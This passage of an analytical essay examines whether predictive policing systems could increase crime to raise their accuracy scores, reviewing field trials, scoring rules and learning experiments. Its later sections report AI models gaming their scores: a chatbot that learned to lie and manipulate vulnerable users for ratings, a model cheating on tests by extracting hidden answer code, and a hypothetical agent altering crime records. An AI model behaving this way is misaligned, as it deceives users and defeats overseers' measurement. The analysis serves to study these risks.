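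A department can get fresh data by leaving some flagged boxes unpatrolled. It should choose them at random, because the boxes that officers skip anyway are likely to differ from the ones they visit. Suppose the flagged boxes would have 20 crimes a month without patrols, and patrols prevent half of them. Leaving a random tenth of the boxes unpatrolled would result in one additional crime a month on average and provide only two crimes a month for the test, so collecting 100 would take more than four years. Leaving half the boxes unpatrolled would cut this to ten months, but it would result in five additional crimes a month, and residents might reasonably object to being in the comparison group.

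The department would also need good records of where officers actually went. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment, recommends continuing to count each hotspot's weekly patrols. Even with such counts, a nearby patrol may make an unpatrolled box safer, or burglars may move there and make it more dangerous, so the forecasts could still affect the crime figures used to test them.

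A test without patrols also doesn't identify where patrols would prevent the most crime. If the boxes on the second map would have had 21 crimes instead of 15, that map would get the better score, even though patrols there still prevented only one crime.

One alternative is to forecast crime separately for each action the police might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct conditional forecast exists even where no ordinary forecast would be correct, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. For the box described earlier, the correct forecast is "60% without a patrol, 20% with one", whatever the police decide.

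A forecast that gives one probability with a patrol and another without is still hard to score, because police either patrol the box that night or they don't, so only one of the two probabilities gets tested. Suppose the chance of a crime is 95% without a patrol and 50% with one. The expected squared error of an honest forecast is 0.0475 if police stay away and 0.25 if they come. A forecaster could get the better score by claiming that the chance is 95% either way. Police would then see no reason to patrol, so the false figure would never be tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to ensure correct forecasts in such settings. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2011 result by Chen and colleagues that accurate conditional forecasts are possible if the decision-maker sometimes acts at random, with some chance of choosing each available action. For police,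 that again means leaving some high-risk boxes without a patrol.

Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true probability that results from it. For squared error, this removes the p(1 − p) term that rewarded making crime more predictable, so a correct forecast of 50% would score as well as a correct forecast of 2%. The true probability is unknown, but multiplying the forecast errors of two boxes with the same chance of crime, instead of squaring one box's error, gives an estimate of the squared gap. Police could patrol as usual. Such pairs are hard to find because the crimes in the two boxes must also be independent, and near-repeat burglaries in neighbouring boxes are not independent.

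## Whether policing guided by forecasts can raise crime

A forecasting program produces only a list of boxes or names, so premise 3 depends on what police do with the list and how people respond to the police. Most field research on predictive policing tests whether it reduces crime, but the same studies could also show an increase. Whether a map increases crime depends on what it is compared with, since it can lead to more crime than a better map would but less than if officers had no map.

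### Los Angeles and Kent

The Los Angeles trials are best known for a 7.4% reduction in crime. Mohler and colleagues based this figure on 510 days of data from three police divisions. They related the number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles reported anywhere in a division each day to the minutes officers spent in the flagged boxes. On days with the algorithm's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average of about 31 minutes per box per day, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, which is 7.4% of the 58.2 the model predicts if officers spend no time in the boxes. On days with an analyst's map, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

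The map officers received was chosen at random, but the time they spent in the boxes depended on how much they had to spare, which was probably less on days with more crime. Recorded crime would then be lower on days with more patrol even if the patrols prevented nothing.

The estimate also seems large for such small areas. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of recorded crime in the silent tests and 3.9% when officers patrolled them. A 7.4% reduction in Southwest's crime would be more than all the crime the boxes would have contained without patrols, so most of the effect would have to lie outside them. This is possible, since Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees an officer may lie low for hours, and that a second sighting may extend the effect. But the problem with busy days seems at least as likely to explain part of the 7.4%.

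The random draw does allow a simpler comparison. In Foothill, police recorded 346 of the target crimes with the algorithm's map and 347 with the analyst's, over 62 days each. In North Hollywood, they recorded 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. The published totals for Southwest leave out some shifts, so they can't be compared this way. The choice of map therefore made little visible difference, although with so few crimes a 5% difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The Kent trial provides no evidence on this question, because it tested only accuracy and no officer acted on the forecasts.

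### Shreveport, Philadelphia and Chicago

In 2012, three police districts in Shreveport, Louisiana, used maps of predicted property crime, while three matched districts used maps of recent crime. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, RAND, 2014) reported no significant difference in property crime between the two groups. Both groups paid officers overtime to patrol their hotspots, so the trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol and could not show how patrols affect crime.

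In the first four of the seven months, property crime in two of the predictive districts was on average 35% lower than in their control districts, a statistically significant difference. Officers' monthly hours on the project then fell, ending more than 60% below where they started. In the last three months, the predictive districts had more crime than the control districts, though the difference was not statistically significant. Crime may have risen because there were fewer patrols, but chance could also explain the change, because the experiment had only three districts in each group and few crimes per month.

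A trial in Philadelphia comes closest to showing that forecast-led patrols raised crime. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In one group, officers learned at roll call which areas a program called HunchLab had flagged. Two other groups also had a car patrol those areas for eight hours a day, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The last group carried on as usual. The trial ran for about three months with forecasts of property crime, then the districts were randomly reassigned and it ran for another three with forecasts of violent crime.

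Property crime was 31% lower than expected where a marked car patrolled, but violent crime was higher. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* reports that, compared with the control districts, violent crime was 24% higher with a marked car and 56% higher where officers had only heard about the boxes at roll call, both statistically significant increases. These increases would also matter for the incentive, because additional crimes inside flagged boxes improve a score such as the PAI.

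It is doubtful that the patrols caused the increases in violent crime. Ratcliffe and colleagues stress that the predicted areas had extremely few crimes, and when counts are that low, a small change is a large percentage. A hypothetical rise from 9 assaults to 14, for example, would be an increase of 56%. The pattern is also odd. If police attention provoked violence, a car that spent its whole shift in the predicted areas should have provoked more of it than a reminder to officers at roll call did, unless the car also deterred much of it. Unmarked cars made no significant difference. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain, since CrimeSolutions reports the fall in property crime as 46%, not 31%.

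In 2013, Chicago's police compiled a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people whom a model rated at highest risk of gun violence, and referred them to local commanders for preventive action. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) looked for effects on the people listed and on the city as a whole. They used propensity-score matching to compare each person on the list with someone who had a similar estimated chance of being on it.

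Fortune (2016) reported that people on the list were no more or less likely than others to become victims of violence, but that police were more likely to arrest them for gun violence. The programme had no effect on wider crime patterns in Chicago. The additional arrests could mean that people on the list committed more crimes, but it seems more likely that officers looked at the list when they had a shooting to solve. Either way, the additional arrests would have raised the list's score if a developer had judged it by how many people on it police later arrested. Hollywood attributed the lack of a preventive effect mostly to how the police carried out the programme, so the study provides little evidence about what a well-run list would do.

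### What happens when a box leaves the map

Jabri studied a change in PredPol's inputs in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people, which she promised not to name. PredPol flagged 24 boxes on the map per district for each day shift, based on past assaults, robberies, car thefts, burglaries from cars and calls about shots fired. On 20 November 2019, police added residential and commercial burglary to these inputs, which changed the boxes it flagged. PredPol kept calculating boxes from the old inputs, but officers no longer saw them.

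Jabri could therefore compare the boxes that the old formula picked while officers were receiving them with those it picked afterwards. She adjusted for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crimes, conditions in the district at the time, and whether the new formula had flagged the same box. Her estimates, per 1,000 boxes and shifts, are:

| Type of incident | Average in boxes picked by the old formula | Effect of being on officers' map | Standard error |
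|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 | 1.5 |
| The same, including the eight surrounding boxes | 25.3 | −4.8 | 2.2 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.5 | +0.6 | 0.3 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 | 0.4 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, but the standard error is large, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. Jabri also compared boxes that had just made it onto the map with boxes that had just missed it, and found a fall of 5.0 per 1,000. She did not have PredPol's original risk figures, so for this comparison she reconstructed its ranking with a neural network. She also had no data on where officers went, so both results show what happened when a box was on the map, whether or not anyone patrolled it.

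Calls about shots fired may have risen without any increase in shooting. Jabri suggests that officers in the box may hear shots and call them in, or that residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby. The true rise is probably smaller than estimated, because the estimate exceeds the average number of calls and so implies that there would be roughly none without the patrols. The forecast used these calls as an input, so by sending officers to a box, the program probably generated some of the data that could keep the box on its map. But serious crime fell by about five times as much as these calls rose, so on balance the patrols seem to have lowered the boxes' predicted risk.

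Traffic incidents also rose, though the increase is only marginally significant. Neither shots fired nor traffic offences are good evidence that police can raise crime, because the number recorded depends heavily on who is there to notice them.

Like Jabri's study, the Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia trials counted only what entered police data, so a drop in reporting could look like a drop in crime. This is hard to believe for car theft, and a 30% drop in reports of serious crime would require a very strong effect on victims' reporting within a single shift. The problem is more serious for violent crime in Philadelphia, where a few more assault reports in each district might have produced the apparent rise.

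### Crime that moves elsewhere

Patrols could raise crime in unpatrolled places if offenders move there, which criminologists call displacement. This raises total crime only if the offenders commit more crimes in the new place than the patrols prevented in the old one.

The field evidence suggests that most prevented crimes do not move far, if they move at all. Jabri's nine boxes together had 4.8 fewer crimes, a larger fall than in the flagged box alone. If all the crimes prevented in the flagged box had moved next door, the effect on the nine boxes together would have been about zero. Mohler and colleagues cite a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers in support of the idea that the benefits of policing a hotspot spread to the surrounding area. Offenders don't seem to have waited for the police to leave, either. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues found that property crime was 40% lower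 than expected in the eight hours after the marked cars' shift.

These studies may have measured displacement too close to the boxes. A burglar with a car can travel further than the next box, and displaced burglaries scattered across a city would be almost impossible to detect. Jabri argues that displacement should be weaker with predictive policing than with ordinary hotspot patrols because offenders can't learn where the boxes will be. That argument is less convincing when the boxes rarely change, as in Southwest Los Angeles, where most were still in place a month later.

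Even if displacement were common, it would not easily improve a system's score. Crimes displaced outside the flagged boxes lower an accuracy score. To count them as correct predictions, the system would have to flag the places where offenders had gone, and the new patrols would presumably displace the offenders again. Displacement could more easily improve a score that leaves out those places or uses them as a comparison group.

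### Stops, arrests and stings

Besides deterring crime, officers sent to a forecast area stop, search and arrest people, which might lead some of those people to offend later. Del Toro and colleagues (2019), in *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops on adolescent black and Latino boys*, repeatedly surveyed boys in the ninth and tenth grades. Boys whom police had stopped reported more delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier delinquency. Psychological distress seemed to account for part of the difference.

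Because the boys described their own behaviour, the result does not depend on what police chose to record. Its weakness is that police did not choose at random which boys to stop. Officers may have stopped boys who were already getting into trouble in ways the surveys missed, such as through new friends. Controlling for past delinquency reduces this problem but does not remove it.

A place-based system has only limited control over such an effect. It determines where officers go but not whom they stop, and in the Los Angeles trials officers chose their own tactics inside the boxes. The boys might also offend months later and somewhere else, when the box is no longer on the map. None of the place-based studies followed the people officers stopped, so a fall in crime during the patrol could easily hide a delayed rise.

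A list of names makes the connection much more direct. Suppose police put 400 people on a list, and 80 of them would commit a violent offence in the following year if police left them alone, a hit rate of 20%. If repeated stops and home visits drove 5% of the other 320 to offend, that would add 16 offenders and raise the hit rate to 24%. The extra crimes would count as correct predictions wherever they took place, so premises 2 and 3 would be about the same change. But police attention might also discourage some of the 80, and deterring 16 of them would cancel the gain. The Chicago study can't show which effect is larger, because its clearest result was about arrests, which police attention could raise without any change in offending.

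Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, conclude that aggressive enforcement of minor laws may provoke more serious offences. They studied a period in late 2014 and early 2015 when police across New York City sharply reduced their stops, summonses and arrests for minor offences during a political dispute. They found that civilians made fewer complaints of major crimes, such as burglary and felony assault, during the slowdown and shortly afterwards.

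Complaints count only reported crimes, so they could have fallen even if crime did not. New Yorkers may have reported less because they saw fewer officers or thought the police were not interested. Reduced reporting seems less likely to explain a fall in complaints of car theft or commercial burglary, where insurers usually want a police report, than a fall in complaints of assault between people who know each other.

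The slowdown also mostly changed what officers did, whereas a map changes where they do it. In Jabri's flagged boxes, traffic incidents apparently rose while serious crime fell, so any crime the policing provoked must have been less than the crime it deterred, or come later, or happened elsewhere. A department that issued many summonses for minor offences in its flagged boxes might get different results. The forecasting program could not order officers to do that, although a score based on arrests would reward it.

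Police could also cause crimes directly through sting operations. In one type, undercover officers open a shop that buys stolen goods so that they can identify the thieves. If the shop pays better than other buyers, or is easier to find, some people may steal things they would otherwise have left alone. None of the field trials described above tested a sting, and a program that ranks boxes could at most help police choose where to put the shop. The thefts would happen wherever thieves found something to steal, often outside the flagged boxes. Arrests at the shop would still improve an arrest score, but the police would have had the idea of using a sting.

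### Places the map leaves out

A system can allow crime in one box by sending a patrol that would have prevented it to a different box, even if none of its tactics are harmful. Jabri's results can be read this way too, because her comparison group is made up of boxes that would have been on the map if the formula had not changed. Leaving such a box off the map was associated with about 2.9 more serious crimes per 1,000 shifts.

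A district with 24 boxes has 8,760 combinations of box and day shift in a year. If a new map sent officers only to places where they deterred nobody, the district would have about 25 more serious crimes a year, or about 42 counting the surrounding boxes. This rough calculation is based on an uncertain estimate, but it means that premise 3 probably holds for neglect. A system could bring about a modest amount of crime by choosing boxes badly, even if every box it chose had a lot of crime.

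If officers patrol the boxes only in their spare time, the worst possible map can at most waste those patrols, returning crime to roughly the level it would have had with no directed patrols. Crime can rise above that level if the department takes officers away from other work. Ratcliffe and colleagues describe a marked car in Philadelphia that was reassigned to the flagged boxes "to the exclusion of most other police work", so the rest of the district had less help from that car than before.

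Nearly all of a district's crime happens outside the flagged boxes. In the Los Angeles trials, 4.2% of recorded target crimes occurred in the algorithm's boxes while officers had its map. Suppose 5 of every 100 crimes would occur in the boxes without patrols, and patrols prevent 30% of those, or 1.5 crimes. If having fewer officers elsewhere raises crime there by 1.6%, that adds about 1.5 crimes and cancels the benefit. Harcourt argues similarly that gains in a profiled group can be lost outside it. To detect a rise of 1.6%, a trial would need far more data than any of these had, and one that measured crime only in and around the flagged boxes would miss the rise altogether.

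Crime in neglected places lowers most scores or leaves them unchanged. It reduces the share of crime inside the flagged boxes and, if victims report it, offsets a fall in recorded crime. If people in those places seldom call the police, the additional crime may not affect the score, in which case the system has no incentive to cause or avoid it.

A system might still gain by neglecting a box now and flagging it later, as in the example with the busy and the quiet box. That example assumed that burglaries multiply quickly if police stay away, but Jabri's figures suggest a much weaker effect. Leaving a box off the map for 1,000 shifts would add about 2.9 serious crimes. If each of those set off another 0.2 crimes, as in the invented example of the self-exciting model, the system could predict about 0.6 further crimes, and only if the box was back on the map in time. Meanwhile, its score would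 lose the 9.3 crimes that the box would have contributed.

The system would lose little by moving patrols to the next box in the ranking if that box were almost as busy. But patrols would prevent crimes there too, and if they prevented about as many, total crime would stay the same. The system would gain only by moving patrols from boxes where they deter crime to equally busy boxes where they don't.

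This kind of neglect would be hard to notice. A commander looking at the map would see officers going to high-crime places, and the forecasts for those places would match the records. The records would also include the crimes that patrols could have prevented elsewhere, but nothing would distinguish them from crimes that would have happened anyway.

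## Whether a learning algorithm would exploit its influence on crime

A system could raise its score by moving patrols away from boxes where they deter crime, but it would learn to do so only if training or selection linked the better score to the earlier choice of boxes. Premise 4 is that this link exists. Whether it does depends on how developers build and update the system, so two systems with the same score can differ on this point.

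### Four ways to build the system

The simplest method is to fit a model to past records once and never update it. Training then compares forecasts only with incidents that have already happened, so no choice of parameters can reduce the error by changing crime. Even if a department's use of the model changed crime over the years, the model would stay the same.

PredPol instead refitted its model every night. Earlier patrols can affect the crime data used to fit a program like this, but the program does not compare maps by what happened after each one was used. Suppose Monday's map leaves out a box, and two additional burglaries happen there by Friday. Saturday's fit raises the forecast for that box, which makes a patrol there more likely.

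In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over many steps. Developers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the earlier example with a busy and a quiet box, flagging the busy box first puts 2 burglaries in the flagged box in week 1 and 1 in week 2. Waiting puts 1 there in week 1 and 4 in week 2. The program will therefore wait if 1 + 4γ is more than 2 + γ, which is true whenever γ is above one third. If the developer sets γ to 0, the program is myopic, meaning it counts only the current week.

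The last method adds an outer loop, in which a vendor runs several versions and keeps the one with the best results. This could happen through ordinary engineering. Mohler and colleagues write that they chose the 365-day window subjectively, made the boxes the size of a city block in one Los Angeles division, and used the same size everywhere. A vendor might reasonably try other values in different cities and keep whichever scored best. If the scores came from live use, they would include each version's effect on crime. Every version could still be a myopic formula like PredPol's, with nothing in its code about influencing crime.

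| Method | How later crime affects the system | Credit for changing crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted once | It doesn't | No |
| Regular retraining | Goes into the next fit as data | Normally no |
| Reinforcement learning over many steps | Counts towards the reward for earlier choices | Yes, if γ is high enough |
| Outer loop | Helps decide which version the vendor keeps | Yes, if each version stays in one place and its score comes from live use |

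### A worse guess that makes later guesses easier

Krueger and colleagues tested some of these methods on two problems, which they call unit tests. A learner fails if it improves its score by changing its own future data instead of in the intended way. They made the problems extremely simple so that any learner to which the incentive was revealed would also pursue it.

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both average zero and the score is the squared error, so zero would be the best guess for each if guesses didn't affect later numbers. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for B, the next A will be exactly zero and therefore easy to predict.

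Suppose A and B otherwise each have a variance of 1. An honest learner has an expected error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A learner that always guesses just above 0.5 for B has an error of about 1.25 on B and none on A. Guessing this way adds about 0.25 to the error on B but removes an error of 1 on the next A.

Ordinary training with gradient descent passed the test. Gradient descent nudges each guess in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. The latest error on B always pulls the guess for B back towards zero, and the calculation doesn't connect that guess with the next A.

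Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop. This method trains many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies keep what the original learners have learned, so if one learner's guess for B drifts above 0.5 and its score improves, that guess spreads. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, even though the score was still the squared error and each learner still trained in the same way.

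### Choosing against one's own future

The repeated-choice test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so the learner was supposed to maximize only the current step's reward and defect. Cooperation therefore counts as failure here, because the learner is giving up reward now for more reward later.

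Ordinary training passed this test too, but population-based training again often failed. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. Larger populations are more likely to include an unusual learner that happens to cooperate and do well, and frequent selection gives that learner more chances to spread.

Population-based training could fail even if selection took place after every step, when it should have been unable to take future rewards into account. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between a learner's present choice and its previous one. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in the better row of the table. One that switches to defecting gets 0.5 once and then −0.5, which is less than the cooperators get.

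Even without an outer loop, a correlation between actions and rewards can lead a program to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues also tested a simple form of Q-learning, which keeps an average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If the program has mostly repeated its previous action, most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection followed defection and earned −0.5. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting, even though defecting always gives a higher immediate reward. The program cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and this behaviour persisted in much longer runs. But this happened only when the researchers started the program in the better row and gave it an invented record of a defection with a bad result; otherwise it always learned to defect.

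Q-learning's failure is fragile, but the mechanism seems relevant to policing because patrol maps can change slowly, as they did in Southwest Los Angeles. If each map had already been in use for a month, its score for a single week would also reflect the effects of its earlier weeks. Someone who compared maps by those scores would think they were measuring only that week's effects.

### A simulated news recommender

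To see whether the same thing happens in a less artificial setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. Users become more interested in the type that was at the top. They also become more likely to return if the top article suited them, and less likely if it didn't.

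The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In one condition, 20 copies trained separately. In the other, an outer loop compared the copies every ten steps and replaced the least accurate with the most accurate. The outer loop made the recommenders learn faster and become more accurate. It also made the mix of users change faster, and made users' interests change both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

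The simulated users would have changed under any recommender, because the researchers built the simulation that way. They changed more with the outer loop, but only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60%. Below that level, they changed less with the outer loop than without it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can detect the incentive. Presumably a weak learner can still gain more by improving its predictions than by changing its users.

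The 60% figure doesn't carry over to policing, because it depends on details such as the number of article types, but the order of events might. If so, a vendor's early rounds of selection would mostly improve the forecasts, and selection for influence on crime would start only after the easy improvements had been made. A good record in the early years would then be weak evidence about later years.

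### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in separate copies of the same environment and move to a different copy at every step. If a learner gives up some reward now to improve its environment, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Learners are selected by how well they do relative to one another, so the one that gave up reward is at a disadvantage.

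This worked well in both unit tests. With Q-learning, no run ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news recommender, context swapping had no clear effect on how much users changed when there was an outer loop, and it hindered learning when there wasn't. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the environment become different over time, so the best behaviour in one is no longer the best in another. Cities differ from the start, so policing looks more like the recommender than the unit tests. Still, moving between cities would probably hurt performance less for a version that consists of a few settings, such as the length of the data window, than for a neural network that had to learn each city.

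The Los Angeles trials did something similar by accident, by switching randomly between the two maps from day to day. If the algorithm's map had let burglaries build up, the analyst's map would have been just as likely to be in use when they happened. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not guarantee that the two kinds of day are independent. Any dependence would make the effect on crime harder to measure, but the random switching means that choosing the better-scoring map would have given neither map credit for raising crime.

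Detecting a feedback loop requires the opposite design, in which each version runs in a separate area. That design also gives a version the most credit for changing crime. A department could use such trials to measure crime without using the resulting accuracy scores to choose between versions.

### Russell's claim about recommenders

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that learning algorithms have already exploited this kind of influence on social media. In *Human Compatible*, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he writes that the way to get more clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He argues that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithms make people more extreme. He repeated the claim in his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Computing's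 *Social media*. If he is right, a system that predicts crime might likewise make a neighbourhood more predictable.

One objection is that most recommenders are designed to optimize for the short term. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that almost every major platform ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them at that moment. Companies do care whether users return next year, but they have no good way to tell how showing a single post affects that. The forum post adds that any gain from changing users would be too small to detect amid the noise, and much smaller than the gain from showing them what they already like. The noise is large because on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

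The objection has weakened as platforms have adopted reinforcement learning. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes optimising for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. In the paper's simulation, a recommender that used reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. A myopic recommender did the same, but less strongly, so a shift in preferences does not by itself show that a system was rewarded in training for causing it.

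Russell is a co-author of that paper, which says that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", so his more confident statements seem to go beyond the evidence. Measuring that influence would also be hard. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that when a system keeps learning, it is difficult to tell whether it has learned about its users, they have changed by themselves, or it has led them to behave in ways that suit its objective. It would likewise be difficult to tell why a police forecast became more accurate every year.

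People can also act as an outer loop, and they can correct a bad score if they judge the system by something besides that score. For example, YouTube used to rank videos by how often people clicked on them, which led to clickbait thumbnails, and in 2012 it switched to expected watch time.

### How much data it would take

Recommender systems get feedback on every post, but a predictive policing system gets much less because serious crimes in any one box are rare. Suppose a vendor compares two versions of its system, one of which has 5% more recorded crimes in its flagged boxes because it lets crime build up. Jabri's estimates implied a similar effect, about 6%, for a neglected box.

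Assume an average of 0.1 recorded crimes per box per week, occurring independently at random, so that the variance is also 0.1. The number of box-weeks needed for each version is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 + 0.1) / 0.005² ≈ 63,000

Here 0.005 is the difference between the two versions, which is 5% of 0.1. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 20 boxes per city, this works out as follows:

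| Where each version runs | Boxes per version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One city | 20 | 60 years |
| 30 cities (half of PredPol's 60 or so customers) | 600 | 2 years |
| 100 cities | 2,000 | 7 months |

An algorithm trained only on one department's crime counts could never learn to exploit its influence on crime, but a large vendor's algorithm might, because software companies normally pool data across cities. This could happen without anyone intending it.

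Most of the assumptions favour the vendor. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) provides a check on the assumed crime rate, using PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey. In boxes that no officer visited, 0.6% of forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault and 0.1% of burglary forecasts matched a reported crime. Each forecast covered a shift of just under 12 hours, so with 14 shifts a week, these figures come to about 0.08 and 0.01 crimes per box per week. At the burglary rate, the vendor would need ten times as much data, or six years with 100 cities per version.

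Plainfield's police also hardly used the forecasts. Officers visited the box in only 129 of 23,760 cases, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. If half of a vendor's customers made as little use of them, the average effect would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the vendor would need four times as much data. Near-repeat crimes also make the counts more variable. If each crime sets off 0.2 others on average, the long-run variance rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.2)², or about 1.6, and so does the amount of data needed. The two groups of cities would also have to be otherwise alike, which is unlikely with 30 in each.

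However, an outer loop can favor one version without a statistically significant difference. A vendor that ran each version in one city for a year would count, on average, about 109 crimes for the version that lets crime build up and 104 for the other. If it kept the version with more recorded crime in its boxes, it would choose the one that lets crime build up about 64% of the time. This bias is real but weak, and better forecasting could easily outweigh it. A difference as large as the one between the algorithm and the analyst in Southwest's silent tests would affect the selection much more than a 5% effect would.

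A developer could also avoid the wait by training the system in a simulation, where 63,000 box-weeks might take only minutes. Carroll and colleagues do something similar for recommenders, using past behaviour to model how users would respond to a new system. A reinforcement learner trained on simulated crime would exploit whatever response to patrols the designers had built in. It would find nothing to exploit in simulators like *FairSense*, where patrols have no effect on crime. Adding deterrence and near-repeats would make the simulator more realistic, but it would also make it possible for the system to learn to wait.

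### Language models and their scores

Experiments with language models show how readily a capable system can find such strategies when it gets plenty of feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot had gone through safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it learned to lie about failed bookings and encourage users' harmful habits when this brought better ratings.

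The closest parallel to policing is a setting in which users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It changed users' behavior to raise its later ratings, as premise 4 requires. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, but argue that it still matters because a chatbot can learn to single out the people on whom a strategy works. In their therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of the total, and it treated the others appropriately.

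The chatbot could learn to exploit its influence much more easily than a crime forecaster could. The harmful-choices setting alone had 25,600 starting situations, feedback arrived within the same short conversation, and the effects were large. A police system that waits weeks for a few additional burglaries has none of these advantages.

Systems can also exploit a score without influencing anybody. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

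The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Tests of this kind are weak evidence of whether a model would let crime happen, but they show that a more capable system can be better at finding ways to score well without doing what the score is meant to reward.

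### A map and an agent

A program like PredPol only ranks boxes, so it can't search for the rule used to score it or do anything outside its formula. An outer loop poses the same danger with such a program, but the program wouldn't learn as quickly, or learn as many different behaviors, as the language models did.

The calculation about box-weeks would matter much less if a department let an AI agent run its deployment, with access to the records system and the power to choose boxes and message officers. This is because a language model that has read about near-repeat burglaries could work out on its first day that waiting might raise the number of crimes in its flagged boxes. To act on this, it would need a tendency to pursue its score by unintended means, which it could have acquired in training on other tasks.

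Such an agent would also have much easier ways to raise its score. The Markup found that some of Plainfield's crime reports gave only an intersection or a rounded street number, so someone had to decide where to map the crime, and that mapping services sometimes placed addresses hundreds of feet off. An agent with permission to correct addresses could move a recorded burglary into a flagged box. It could also reclassify an incident or delay entering one until the next shift. Any of these would work faster and more reliably than letting burglaries multiply, and they resemble the cheating that METR describes.

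A department could prevent this by giving the agent no access to the records and having someone else calculate the score. That seems clearly worth doing, but the agent could then raise the score mainly through its choice of patrols. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem when they used another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data. The filter helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. In policing, the subtler form would be a slightly worse patrol map, which is much harder to spot than an altered address.

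## Incentives of police departments and software vendors

Police were altering crime records to improve their results long before anyone sold them forecasting software. In a 1976 paper, later reprinted, the psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) stated what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." Judging officers by crime figures can therefore lead to both false figures and worse policing. Worse policing could increase crime, while false figures alone would not.

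Campbell illustrates both problems with clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that police solve. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved the crime, which only falsified the figure. But Campbell also cites Skolnick, who reported that burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some that Skolnick believed they had not committed. These deals changed how the courts punished burglars. They might even have encouraged burglary, although Campbell gives no evidence of this and calls his evidence in general "predominantly anecdotal".

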